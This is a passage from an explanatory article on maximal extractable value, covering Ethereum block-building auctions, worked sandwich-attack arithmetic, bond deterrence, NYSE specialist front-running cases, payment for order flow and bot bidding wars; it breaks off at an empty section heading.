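# Maximal extractable value as a measure of what a privileged position is worth

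## How control over order and information becomes profit

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the most profit anyone can obtain from a given state of a ledger by choosing which transactions to include, leave out or insert, and in what order. The term comes from public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers keep in sync by agreeing on successive batches of transactions, called blocks. On a blockchain that hosts trading and lending, whoever assembles a block sets the order of its transactions, which determines who buys at the low price and who at the high one. A stockbroker who learns of a client's order before the rest of the market is in a similar position, and so is a software service that passes on other people's requests. Blockchains differ mainly in that every completed transaction stays public, in order, so outsiders can later work out much of what the intermediaries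 took.

In August 2014, a year before the Ethereum blockchain opened, a trader writing as pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners, the operators who would produce its blocks, could see a pending trade and place their own trades on either side of it, according to *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value*, a survey of the field by Mancino and Sevim (2026). Daian and colleagues named the problem "miner extractable value" in 2020, and researchers have studied it most on Ethereum. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (2024) gives two reasons the word "miner" no longer fit. Ethereum replaced its miners in September 2022 with validators, who lock up a deposit for the right to take part, and traders who produced no blocks could also extract the value.

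The term maximal extractable value (MEV) may belong to blockchains, but the question of what it is worth to stand between other people and their transactions also applies to ordinary markets. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a paper from the EU's securities regulator, treats MEV as exclusive to blockchains, on the ground that an ordinary exchange has a central operator who enforces one queue, often first come, first served. That describes the queue fairly but leaves out the broker who hears of an order before it joins any queue. ESMA itself likens part of MEV to front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming), which is unlawful in ordinary markets because it abuses non-public information and the intermediary's duty to the client.

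### From a user's order to a block

A user who wants to swap one token for another on Ethereum writes a transaction and signs it with a private key. The signature stops anyone else from changing the contents, but it does not fix the transaction's place in line. By default, the user's software sends the transaction to a computer on the network, which passes it to its neighbours. The transaction then waits in the public mempool, a pool of pending transactions that anyone can see, until it enters a block. As ESMA points out, a decentralised network has practically no way to produce timestamps that are both precise and proof against manipulation, so nobody can enforce an order of arrival.

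Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. For each slot, the protocol picks one validator, called the proposer, to publish the next block. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value II* (2023) describes this as a temporary monopoly, because during that slot the proposer alone may include, exclude or reorder pending transactions.

A proposer could look for extractable value itself, but the work takes specialised programs and fast market data, and most proposers leave it to searchers. These are traders, usually programs, that pay to have their transactions placed where they profit. *Boost+* (2026) explains how a searcher packs its transactions into a bundle, a sequence that may include somebody else's pending trade, and attaches a bid stating how much of the profit it will hand over. Searchers send bundles privately so that others can't copy them. Ethereum's documentation page *Maximal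 extractable value (MEV)* describes bots that watch the mempool, copy any transaction that looks profitable, put in their own address, simulate the result and resubmit the copy with a higher fee.

Bundles go to builders, specialists that assemble whole blocks and bid to have them published. A builder combines the bundles with transactions from the public mempool and with private order flow, meaning transactions that users send directly to chosen builders or services. It searches for the most valuable combination that fits into one block. Prices elsewhere keep changing while it works, so it keeps revising both the block and its bid. Within one slot, the builders may submit thousands of bids, according to *From PBS to ePBS* (2026).

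The builder and proposer have good reason to distrust each other. If the builder sent its full block first, the proposer could copy the profitable trades and pay nothing. If the proposer committed first, the builder might deliver an invalid block or skip the payment. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) explains how an intermediary called a relay addresses both problems. The builder gives the relay the full block, and the relay shows the proposer only the bid and the header, a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. The relay releases the block only after the proposer signs the header with the highest bid. To save time, some relays check payment and validity afterwards. Signing two blocks in the same slot is an offence that puts the proposer's deposit of 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at risk, which deters it from substituting a better block of its own once it has seen the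 contents.

MEV-Boost is the software through which proposers run this auction, and over 90% of Ethereum's blocks came through it when *SoK: Preconfirmations* (2025) appeared.

The arrangement splits control and information among several parties. Searchers see the public mempool. Builders also see the bundles that searchers send them and the orders that users hoped to keep private. The relay sees finished blocks and every bid it receives, while the proposer, who formally holds all the power, sees only the block's fingerprint and the bid until it has signed. The relay can suppress bids, fail to deliver a block or profit from what it learns, and Ethereum's protocol cannot verify any of this, as *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) notes. Ethereum's developers plan to move the exchange between builder and proposer into the protocol, which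 would remove the need for relays but keep the auction. In late November 2026 that change was running on one test network and due on a second on 15 December, with no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

### The maximum, and the part that someone takes

Mancino and Sevim write the definition in one line. Let s be the current state of the ledger, A the set of pending actions, and Σ(A) the set of all orderings of all subsets of A. Then

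MEV(s, A) = max profit(s, σ), taken over every σ in Σ(A).

"Subsets" covers the power to leave things out, and "orderings" the power to rearrange what stays. The power to insert is easy to miss in this notation, because it depends on A containing whatever the party in control could write itself as well as what others have sent in. *Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) had already made this explicit in the first formal definition, which takes the largest increase in the balance of a player's accounts across all the valid blocks that player could build from the mempool and its own transactions.

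The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of pending actions. Three actions allow 16 sequences, counting the empty block, and ten allow 9,864,101. Nobody tries every sequence for a full block, so most published figures for potential MEV come from a search of known strategies or from a simplified model. For some simple cases, however, researchers have used a proof assistant to check upper bounds.

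The definition also applies to only one state at a time. Babel and colleagues give the example of a transaction that would pay a miner 1 ETH now, but 10 ETH after another player changes a contract. A miner who maximises profit block by block takes the 1 ETH and forgoes the other 9. Babel and colleagues accept this limitation because finding a maximum over all future states would require knowing everyone else's strategy.

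Realised extractable value is the part of MEV that someone is observed to have taken. It can never exceed MEV and usually falls short, because competitors interfere with each other, transactions fail or arrive late, and execution costs money. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) compared observed profits with an earlier estimate that an ideal attacker could have made 98.15 ETH from 7,793 trades on the first version of Uniswap, an on-chain exchange, over a million blocks. It found that attackers had made 62.13 ETH, or 63.3% of that amount. The estimate covers only one kind of attack on one small exchange, so the shortfall against everything a fully informed block producer could have done was presumably larger.

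### Arbitrage, liquidations and sandwiches

Most of the extraction that researchers have catalogued falls into a few categories. Arbitrage means buying an asset in one market and selling it for more in another. On a blockchain, both trades fit into a single transaction that either completes or has no effect, so the trader risks little beyond a fee. Ethereum's documentation links to a transaction in which a searcher turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 by trading between two on-chain exchanges. Liquidation involves a loan whose borrower has locked up collateral worth more than the debt, perhaps 150% of it. If the collateral's value falls below the required ratio, the lending program lets anyone repay debt and take collateral at a discount, which goes to whoever acts first.

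Arbitrage and liquidation usually work by back-running, which means trading immediately after an event to profit from the price change it caused. The event may be a large trade that makes prices differ between two exchanges, or a price update that leaves a borrower with too little collateral. A sandwich attack adds front-running, since the attacker buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it.

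Sources disagree on how risky a sandwich attack is. Ethereum's documentation calls it riskier than arbitrage because the attacker's purchase and sale are separate transactions with a stranger's trade in between. ESMA considers it free of execution risk when the purchase and sale are submitted in one bundle. Both can be right, since the first describes an attacker working through the open mempool and the second describes one with the cooperation of a builder, who sets the order of transactions and can so remove nearly all the risk.

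ESMA also relays a distinction between types of extraction based on the information they require. Some require only the ledger and the public mempool, while others depend on outside information, such as a price on a centralised exchange (one run by a company) or access to private orders.

### A sandwich, step by step

Many on-chain exchanges are automated market makers, programs that hold two assets and set a price from the ratio of their holdings. The most common rule keeps the product of the two holdings constant. For example, a pool with no fees that holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, has a product of 2 billion and a starting price of 2,000 USDC per ETH.

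A victim sends an order to spend 100,000 USDC. Without interference, the order raises the pool's USDC to 2,100,000, so its ETH must fall to 2 billion ÷ 2,100,000 = 952.38. The victim receives the difference, 47.62 ETH, at an average price of 2,100 USDC per ETH.

Now an attacker gets in first.

1. The attacker spends 50,000 USDC. The pool holds 2,050,000 USDC and 975.61 ETH, and the attacker has 24.39 ETH.
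2. The victim's 100,000 USDC goes in. The pool holds 2,150,000 USDC and 930.23 ETH. The victim receives 45.38 ETH, at an average price of about 2,204.
3. The attacker sells its 24.39 ETH back. The pool's ETH rises to 954.62, its USDC falls to about 2,095,070, and the attacker collects about 54,930.

The attacker makes about 4,930 USDC by holding ETH through the victim's trade. This profit depends entirely on the order of the trades. If the attacker's purchase and sale both come before the victim's trade, or both after it, the round trip earns nothing.

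The money comes out of the victim's side of the bargain. The victim ends up 2.24 ETH short, and those 2.24 ETH stay in the pool. The pool has paid out 4,930 USDC more than it otherwise would, which is just what it would have paid for 2.24 ETH after an undisturbed purchase. In effect the attacker has sold the victim's missing ETH. It follows that the profit depends only on how much ETH the victim ends up with, call it m:

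profit = 2,100,000 − 2,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 − m).

Traders protect themselves with a slippage limit, which sets how much worse than the quote a trade can be before it fails. A sandwich only works if the victim's trade goes through and pushes the price up between the attacker's purchase and sale, so the attacker has to hold back. Qin and colleagues call this "tolerating" front-running. In the example, the victim loses 4.7% of the expected ETH. A 1% limit would have made the victim's trade fail, and the attacker would have had to sell its 24.39 ETH back for the 50,000 it paid, less transaction costs. The limit is sent with the order, and an attacker who can read it will buy exactly as much as the limit allows.

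| Victim's slippage limit | Least ETH the victim accepts | Attacker's largest first purchase (USDC) | Attacker's profit (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.38 | 5,141 | 525 |
| 1% | 47.14 | 10,321 | 1,049 |
| 5% | 45.24 | 53,224 | 5,237 |

For small limits, the profit is slightly more than the limit times the size of the trade. With no limit, only the attacker's capital restricts the profit. A first purchase of 2,000,000 USDC would leave the victim with 12.2 ETH and the attacker with a profit of about 75,300 USDC, and as the purchase grows, the profit approaches the victim's whole 100,000 USDC. Pool fees and payments for placement reduce these profits in practice, but the most an attacker could take from this order still ranges from about 500 USDC to nearly 100,000 USDC, depending on the limit the victim chose.

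### What the position itself adds

Some of a proposer's profit would be available without control over the order, so total profit does not measure what that control is worth. Suppose there is no victim's trade to exploit, the same pool prices ETH at 2,000 USDC, and ETH trades at 2,100 on another, much deeper on-chain exchange. Anyone can buy 24.10 ETH from the pool for about 49,390 USDC and sell it at 2,100, for a profit of about 1,220 USDC. Since this trade is open to anyone who has or can borrow the money, not all of the 1,220 should be credited to the proposer's position.

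Position value is the best payoff a party could get with control over order or early information, minus the best payoff it could get as an ordinary participant. If nobody else has noticed the price gap, the ordinary participant also makes 1,220 USDC, and the position adds nothing. But price gaps between on-chain exchanges attract many searchers. Ethereum's documentation reports that searchers may have to give up 90% or more of their revenue to win such a trade. An ordinary participant who gives up 90% keeps 122 USDC, so being the proposer is worth the other 1,098. The proposer can also collect this value without trading, by selling the slot to the highest bidder, because competition among searchers will push the winning bid to about the same amount.

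How much of the profit is position value depends more on secrecy than on skill. When the sandwich victim's order is in the public mempool, ordinary searchers can compete for the 4,930 USDC, and position value is again the part they would bid away. When the order goes privately to one builder, or to one stockbroker, outsiders cannot see it and so cannot trade around it. The most they can earn from it is zero, so the whole 4,930 USDC is position value.

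Other researchers use different baselines, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value II* starts from a block ordered by transaction fees and counts as MEV whatever a validator gains by departing from that order. The closest formal measure to position value is in Bartoletti and Zunino's *A theoretical basis for MEV* (2023), which computes MEV with the current mempool and again with an empty one, and calls the difference "bad" MEV. Arbitrage on a pool that is already mispriced is possible in both cases, so it cancels out. A sandwich on a balanced pool needs a victim's transaction, so its full value counts as "bad" MEV. This is a good way to separate predatory MEV from the MEV that keeps prices in line, but it does not isolate the value of privilege, because an ordinary searcher can also read a public mempool. An outsider who buys a place in the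 block at a high price and sandwiches somebody has extracted "bad" MEV without holding a privileged position.

Papers even disagree on how the value available to a privileged party relates to the value available to everyone else. Babel and colleagues call miner extractable value a superset of what ordinary users and bots can capture, since a miner can do anything they can and more. *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* (2023) treats privileged value as a subset of MEV, which it takes to include everything that anyone can extract. Because of this difference in terminology, a figure labeled "MEV" may or may not include profits that required no privilege.

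### What would stop an intermediary from taking it

People who rely on an intermediary often ask it to post a bond, money or assets that it forfeits if caught breaking the rules. An Ethereum validator's 32 ETH is one. Let B be the bond, q the probability that the intermediary gets caught and loses it, L the future income it can expect to lose by defecting, and G what it gains by defecting over behaving honestly. A party that cares only about money stays honest if

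q × B + L ≥ G.

Suppose a builder posts a bond to back its promise not to sandwich its customers, outsiders would detect one breach in ten, and the builder has no future income at stake. The customer with the 1% limit and the customer with no limit placed the same order in the same pool. The first customer's order is worth 1,049 USDC to an attacker, so the bond must be about 10,500 USDC to protect it. Protecting the second customer against a builder with 2,000,000 USDC to spend requires a bond of about 753,000 USDC.

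The inequality has to hold whenever the intermediary has a chance to defect, because the intermediary chooses when to do so. If 9,990 of 10,000 jobs offer a gain of 10 dollars from cheating and the other ten offer 10,000 dollars each, the average gain is about 20 dollars. A certain forfeit of 100 dollars is five times that average and deters cheating on nearly every job, but an intermediary that waits for one of the ten still gains 9,900 dollars after paying the forfeit. Although the average determines whether the position provides a good living, the bond has to be set against the largest gain that could arise while it is in force. Future income also helps deter cheating, but L shrinks as an intermediary nears the end of its business, and one that is about to leave has almost no future income to lose.

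When Ethereum still relied on mining, a miner could also defect against the chain itself by refusing to build on a published block and mining a rival version to capture the value inside. According to Qin and colleagues, a rational miner with a tenth of the network's computing power would do so once the opportunity exceeded four times the block reward. The largest single extraction they found in 32 months of data was worth 4.1 million dollars, or 616.6 times the reward. The threshold of four applies to a system Ethereum has since abandoned, and validators today face different penalties, but the gap between 4 and 616.6 is too large to be explained by the details of the model.

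A bond also deters only acts that the rules forbid. Ethereum penalises a proposer for signing two blocks in one slot, but it has no rule about the order of transactions inside a block, so a proposer can publish a block full of sandwich attacks without risking any of its deposit.

The G in the inequality is a potential value, but the public record contains only realised ones. The largest recorded theft is what one party took on one day, with the capital it had and against the competition it faced. A better-placed party might have taken more from the same state. The formal maximum does not settle the value of G either, at least in its single-block form. Bartoletti and Zunino note that theirs leaves out an adversary whose move in one block yields a profit only in a later one. An intermediary waiting for the right moment to defect is that kind of adversary.

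## Stockbrokers, exchange specialists and payment for order flow

A stockbroker who receives a large order knows that someone is about to buy, how much, and roughly how the purchase will affect the price. Stock markets dealt with the profit this makes possible long before public blockchains existed, mainly through legal duties. Enforcement cases record how much intermediaries took when they broke those duties, and payments from trading firms to brokers show the price of using customers' orders lawfully.

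### A broker ahead of its client

Suppose sellers offer 10,000 shares of a company at $20.00, another 10,000 at $20.01, and so on in one-cent steps. A client asks a broker to buy 50,000 shares. An honest broker buys the cheapest 50,000 shares, and the client pays $1,001,000, an average of $20.02 a share.

A broker who front-runs the order first buys the 10,000 shares at $20.00 for itself. The client's order then takes the shares at $20.01 to $20.04, and the broker supplies the last 10,000 from its own account at $20.05, the next price in the queue. The client pays $1,001,500, which is $500 more than it would have paid without the front-running, and the broker makes that $500. If the broker bought all 50,000 shares first and charged the client the next five prices, it would make $2,500. A price limit on the client's order would cap the profit, much as a slippage limit does on an automated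 market maker. All of the profit is position value, because nobody else can see the order. The client sees an average price that is higher by a cent or a few cents, which looks like ordinary market movement.

Since clients can rarely catch this themselves, the law puts the burden on the broker. A US broker owes its customers "best execution", which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available. An enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), explains that the duty derives in part from the common law of agency, which obliges an agent to act only in its principal's interest. Exchanges added their own rules. Rule 92 of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which the SEC's *In the Matter of SIG Specialists, Inc* (2004) quotes, barred members from buying for their own account if they knew of a customer's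 unexecuted order to buy at the same price, and likewise for selling.

### What the specialists saw

The best-documented breaches of these duties took place on the NYSE floor between 1999 and 2003. The exchange assigned each listed stock to a specialist firm, and anyone who wanted to trade the stock there had to go through that firm. Most orders arrived electronically on a workstation called the Display Book, which showed the specialist the orders on both sides of the market and highlighted those that could trade at once. Others came from brokers standing at the specialist's post. Orders waited until the specialist dealt with them, so unlike today's high-speed traders, he did not have to act faster than anyone else.

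In return for this view, specialists had to pair customers' buy and sell orders whenever the orders matched, and to trade for their own firm's account when there were no customers on the other side. They could trade for the firm only when it was reasonably necessary to keep the market fair and orderly.

Some specialists stepped between customers whose orders matched, a practice called interpositioning. If the bid was $25.00 and the ask was $25.01, the specialist should have paired the two customers at one of those prices. Instead he bought from the seller at $25.00, sold to the buyer at $25.01 and kept the cent. The SEC's order against SIG Specialists, one of the smaller firms, describes a case from 4 November 2002. At 1:39:11 pm the Display Book showed one order to buy 2,000 shares of Analog Devices and orders to sell 3,400. The specialist sold 2,000 shares to the buyer from the firm's account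 at $30.96, then lowered the price and bought 700 from a waiting seller at $30.92. The second trade was reported six seconds after that snapshot of the screen, and the firm made $28 without risk on those 700 shares. Interpositioning was hard to do by accident, because pairing two orders at the last price took two keystrokes and stepping between them usually took several more.

Trading ahead was the other main abuse. In a falling market, a specialist might sell the firm's own shares to a waiting buyer before filling a customer's matching sell order, which would then fetch a lower price. Unlike interpositioning, this could leave the firm with a position that might gain or lose value. Still, trading ahead caused $1,684,525 of the $2,045,571 that SIG's customers lost, while interpositioning caused $282,983. The rest came from orders that customers cancelled after the specialist had traded ahead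 of them.

### What the firms paid, and how the prosecutions ended

Five specialist firms settled with the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange in March 2004 for $241.8 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. Their payments ranged from $16.3 million for Bear Wagner to $63.5 million for LaBranche (SEC, 2004). Two smaller firms settled in July, which brought the total to $247,028,778, according to the Justice Department's *Specialist Cases*. *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), the SEC's order against the exchange for failing to police its floor, put the losses of all seven firms' customers at more than $158 million.

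If the customers' losses roughly equal the firms' gains, the firms paid back about 1.6 times what they had taken. In the inequality q × B + L ≥ G, a forfeit of that size deters cheating on its own only if the chance of getting caught is above 64%. For most of the period, that chance must have looked far lower. The exchange's automated surveillance raised an alert only when a specialist traded ahead of an order that had been visible for 90 seconds (later 60). It also ignored cases where the gap between bid and ask was below 6.25 cents until June 2002, nearly a year and a half after the smallest possible gap had dropped to one cent. Analysts generally looked at one randomly chosen day a month for each firm. The system still produced close to 4,000 alerts from 1999 through 2002, and the analysts referred about 200 of them for investigation.

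The case of David Finnerty, who handled General Electric and other stocks for Fleet Specialist, gives the closest view of what one specialist earned from the position. The trial evidence, as summarised by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in *United States v. Finnerty* (2008), attributed 26,283 interpositioning trades to him. They made $4.5 million for his firm, an average of about $171 each, and 95% of them were profitable. Fleet generally paid a specialist 15 to 20% of his profits, so Finnerty's own share would have been $675,000 to $900,000. A defence expert calculated that these trades were only 0.94% of all those he executed.

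Finnerty's gains were small, frequent and close to certain, unlike the rare, very large opportunities that make bonds hard to set. According to The New York Sun's *Fifteen Traders Charged With Improper Trading*, the NYSE compared the specialist firms' $155 million in illegal profits with $50 trillion of trades over five years. That is about 31 cents for every $100,000 traded, too little for a customer to notice but enough, over five years, to be worth taking. Finnerty's interpositioning fell almost to zero shortly after he learned of the exchange's investigation, so what the specialists took was limited partly by how much they thought they could get away with.

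Prosecutors charged 15 specialists with securities fraud in April 2005. Defence lawyers argued that people with seven-figure incomes would not bother to steal pennies and that the government had picked out innocent mistakes on fewer than 1% of trades, according to 6abc's *Court Overturns Convictions of NYSE Specialists* (2008). The extra keystrokes fit poorly with a claim of innocent mistakes, as does the testimony of three former clerks that Finnerty had directed the trades, and a jury convicted him.

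The trial judge nevertheless set the verdict aside, and in July 2008 the appeals court agreed. The statute requires manipulation or deception. The government had dropped any claim of manipulation, and it had identified nothing that Finnerty communicated to his customers, true or false. Prosecutors had compared him to a bank teller who pockets one deposit a day. The court considered that theft, which is fraud only if the thief deceives someone or owes the victim a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty), and prosecutors had not tried to prove such a duty at trial. Prosecutors also pointed out that Finnerty could see every pending order and set the price. The court allowed that he may have profited unfairly from superior information but held that neither unfairness nor breaking an exchange's rule is in itself fraud.

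Twelve days later the same court reversed the convictions of two more specialists, Michael Hayward and Michael Stern, because both sides conceded that the evidence was largely the same. A trial judge then set aside two guilty pleas, and none of the 15 criminal cases survived, according to *Federal Judge Vacates Guilty Pleas Against Three NYSE Traders*, a blog post by the law firm Shepherd Smith Edwards & Kantas. The duty to customers was clear enough that the firms had to pay a quarter of a billion dollars, but none of the specialists went to prison over it.

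### How a broker sells its customers' orders

Brokers can also profit from customers' orders lawfully. Payment for order flow is money that a trading firm pays a broker for sending it those orders. The buyers are usually wholesalers, firms that fill retail orders from their own accounts or pass them on to other venues. With invented numbers, a purchase goes like this:

1. A customer orders 100 shares through an app. The best public prices are $50.00 for sellers and $50.10 for buyers, and the ten cents between them are the spread.
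2. The broker sends the order to a wholesaler instead of an exchange.
3. The wholesaler sells the customer 100 shares at $50.08. The two cents by which this beats the public price are called price improvement, and they save the customer $2.00.
4. The wholesaler pays the broker half a cent a share, or $0.50. This rebate is the payment for order flow.
5. The wholesaler later buys 100 shares to replace those it sold. If it pays $50.05 on average, the midpoint of the spread, it is left with $2.50.

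The wholesaler can afford all this because its customers are uninformed. A trading firm that posts prices on an exchange has to trade with anyone who accepts them. Suppose that four in five buyers there know nothing special, so the stock is still worth $50.05 after they buy. The fifth is a fund whose research is right, and the stock rises to $50.30. A firm that sells to all of them at $50.10 makes five cents a share on each of the first four and loses 20 cents a share on the fund, so it only breaks even. A wholesaler that receives orders only from the uninformed four makes five cents a share every time. It can give half of that to the customer and the broker and still make a good profit without trading ahead of anyone.

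Sorting orders this way also worsens the public price, a cost that does not appear on the customer's receipt. If half the uninformed buyers leave the exchange for a wholesaler, the fund's orders become one in three of those that remain, and the firm on the exchange must charge about $50.13 to break even. Price improvement would then look more generous, because it is measured against that worse public price.

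### Robinhood's bargain

Robinhood opened its commission-free brokerage in 2015 and had 9 million approved accounts by June 2019. From 2015 to mid-2016, payment for order flow made up more than 80% of its revenue. In 2016 it began negotiating with trading firms directly, and some of them warned that higher payments would leave less for price improvement. At least one said that large retail brokers typically obtained four times as much in price improvement for their customers as they took in payments, a split of 80/20. Robinhood explicitly offered to accept less price improvement in exchange for higher payments, and settled on roughly the reverse split, 20/80. In mid-2017 one firm refused to keep paying that much, and Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

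In the example above, reversing the split would leave the wholesaler with the same $2.50, but the customer would pay $50.095 a share instead of $50.08, and the broker would collect $2.00 instead of $0.50. The extra 1.5 cents a share would make a competitor charging a $5 commission cheaper for any order above 333 shares. The threshold was lower for Robinhood's actual customers. The company's own analysis in March 2019 concluded that, for most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would have done better elsewhere, even after paying a commission of about $5. Compared with competitors, customers lost more than $15 in price improvement on each order over 500 shares, and more than $23 on each order over 2,000 shares.

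The SEC put the total loss at about $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, after subtracting the commissions that competitors would have charged. That sum covers only "certain" orders, so it is not the net result for all Robinhood customers. Someone who bought ten shares at a time probably saved more on commissions than they lost to the worse price.

Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC alleged that Robinhood had omitted the payments when it told customers how it made money, had claimed that its execution matched or beat other brokers' when its own data showed otherwise, and had not properly checked whether the high payments were hurting prices. The SEC did not object to the payments themselves. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had already faulted Robinhood's reviews for looking only at trading firms that were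 paying it. Robinhood's chief legal officer responded that the settlement concerned "historical practices", according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $65 million to end SEC probe into stock orders*.

The negotiation is more useful than the penalty for valuing a broker's position. Of two brokers with equally attractive orders, one could receive four times the payment of the other, depending on how much each asked the wholesaler to pass on to customers. An outsider who looked only at the payments would wrongly conclude that one broker's orders were worth four times as much.

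### Identical orders at several brokers

If payment for order flow determined customers' prices, brokers that take it should get their customers worse prices than brokers that don't. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, tested this by placing 85,000 orders through six accounts at five brokers from December 2021 to June 2022, making the same trades in the different accounts at the same time. According to CXO Advisory's *Actual Stock Trading Frictions by Broker* (2022), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, brokers received payment for order flow on four of the six accounts, and orders from five of the accounts went to the same six wholesalers.

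The average cost of buying and then selling, before any commission, ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% across the accounts, or from $7 to $46 on a $10,000 position. The gap arose because wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. But the size of the payments did not explain which brokers got the worse prices.

That result weakens the simplest argument against payment for order flow, which is that every cent the broker receives comes out of the customer's price. It does not contradict the findings against Robinhood, which concern an earlier period and an arrangement in which the broker took an unusually large share. It suggests that the payment is often the smaller part of what a customer has at stake when choosing a broker. A broker that never compares prices can cost its customers far more than it earns from their orders, and the difference goes to the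 wholesaler.

Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, found signs of such neglect. Using 150,000 randomised trades, they showed that some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker's customers, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, sending orders to the wholesalers with the best past prices cut trading costs by 34%. When a new wholesaler entered the market, the existing ones cut customers' costs by 14%, so they could evidently have charged less before.

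### A fair price or a conflict of interest

Defenders of the payment see it as a market price for the broker's steady supply of orders that are safe to fill. Customers receive part of the payment through lower commissions, and large US brokers stopped charging commissions in 2019. City AM's *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder*, an opinion piece, adds that market makers compete for retail orders and often offer slightly better prices than exchanges.

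Critics answer that the money goes to the wrong party. The broker chooses how much goes to the customer as price improvement and how much it keeps as payment. Customers can see that they pay no commission but have little way of telling whether they could have bought for a cent less. Brokers therefore compete more on commissions than on price improvement, and a broker can keep a larger share without necessarily losing customers. The evidence from Robinhood supports the critics' claim about the incentive. The experiment gives less support to banning the payment, since brokers' prices differed widely for reasons that had little to do with it.

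The European Union still banned payment for order flow, through Article 39a of its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, in force since 28 March 2024. JD Supra's *How does revised MiFIR address PFOF?* (2024) explains that investment firms may not accept payment for sending client orders to a particular venue if the clients are retail or have opted to be treated as professionals. Only Germany used a temporary exemption, which ended on 30 June 2026. Trade Republic, a large German broker, now charges €1 to settle an order and €2 if the client picks the venue, according to Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*.

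Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban* (2026) describes a notice that BaFin, the German financial regulator, published on 22 July 2026 about what it expected of online brokers. The notice rules out several ways around the ban on payment for order flow. PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force* describes an arrangement in which a trading venue charges a fee well above its costs and its profits flow to a broker in the same corporate group. The ban does not make orders less valuable to whoever fills them, so brokers still have a reason to look for other ways to be paid for them.

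The United States has relied on disclosure. Under the rules as the SEC described them in its Robinhood order, a broker may accept payment for order flow if the payment does not interfere with best execution and the broker describes the terms in quarterly reports. Global Trading's *Robinhood hit with US$45m SEC fine as market maker payments surge* reports that trading firms' payments to Robinhood were surging about four years after the penalties. The United Kingdom banned the practice more than a decade ago, but City AM reports that its regulator is reviewing the ban.

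### What the payment measures

Payment for order flow is what a wholesaler pays a broker for the lawful use of customers' orders, after giving the customers price improvement and keeping its own share. It does not measure what the broker could take by breaking its duty, because the two amounts depend on opposite kinds of order. A wholesaler pays for orders such as a purchase of 100 shares because they barely move the price, and for the same reason trading ahead of them earns almost nothing. The 50,000-share order in the first example is worth front-running because it moves the price, which would also make a wholesaler wary of filling it.

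When specialists stepped between two customers, they profited from ordinary orders mostly by keeping the spread, rather than by predicting anything. A wholesaler now earns much the same income openly and gives some of it back, but has no obligation to pair customers with each other first. Whether such profit comes from an abuse of position or a business model therefore depends partly on the duty attached to the position, and can't be determined from the amount alone.

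In the bond inequality, payment for order flow therefore belongs with future income, L, not with the gain from defecting, G. A broker that earns most of its revenue from wholesalers has a good deal to lose if it drives away its customers or loses its licence. Its gain from defecting depends on the most that a client's order might move the price, and on how much of its own money it could trade ahead of that order.

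## Front-running and sandwich attacks on Ethereum's public queue

Everyone can see an order in Ethereum's public mempool, whereas a stockbroker who trades ahead of a client is usually the only one who knows about the client's order. Knowing about a mempool order early is therefore worth little by itself, and traders compete for the place just before or just after it. Until September 2022, miners could sell those places, and for several years traders bid for them publicly.

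### Bidding wars between bots

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, recorded this bidding as it happened. A bot raises its bid by resending the same transaction with a higher fee, and only one version can enter the ledger. To record the versions that never did, the researchers ran six Ethereum nodes around the world and collected nine months of data. They focused on the simplest kind of arbitrage, in which one transaction makes several trades and leaves the trader with a gain in every asset traded.

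One such opportunity arose on 15 November 2018, when somebody offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market price, probably by mistake. Anyone who bought the token elsewhere and resold it to this buyer could make about 0.79 ETH. Two bots competed for this profit. Ethereum charges fees per unit of gas, a measure of computation, and miners normally put the transactions with the highest price per unit first, so the two tried to outbid each other. The first bot opened at 25 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit. Within 14 seconds, the bots had sent 85 bids in total.

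The winning bid was 134 gwei, sent after about five seconds. The winner paid 0.015 ETH, or 2% of its revenue, and the loser paid about 0.004 ETH for a transaction that failed. Both bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds. By then the winner was offering 7,716 gwei, which would have cost it about 0.87 ETH, more than the trade brought in.

Miners produced blocks at random intervals, about 15 seconds apart on average, so a bot did best to start with a low bid and raise it only as needed. The miner's income from the contest therefore depended largely on when the block was ready. The most common node software required each bot to raise its own previous bid by at least 12.5%, and over time most bots settled on raises of 12.5% or 15%. Daian and colleagues show that two bots can keep taking turns making small raises without communicating. If one jumps ahead, the other bids until no profit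 is left, so both do better by raising slowly. At the minimum raise, it would take 17 rounds for all the revenue to reach the miner.

They do not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly, since perfect cooperation would have left them no reason to bid against each other. Still, across 138,948 of these arbitrages, many of them uncontested, the median winner kept 65% of the revenue, before subtracting what it had spent on failed attempts.

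Revenue from this kind of arbitrage came to more than $6 million by early 2019. This is a lower bound because it covers only a handful of exchanges and leaves out sandwich attacks and liquidations. Miners could have made these trades themselves and kept all the revenue, but they seem to have left them to the bots. The bots' transactions were spread evenly across the mining pools, with no sign that particular miners and bots were working together.

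### Rewriting yesterday's trades

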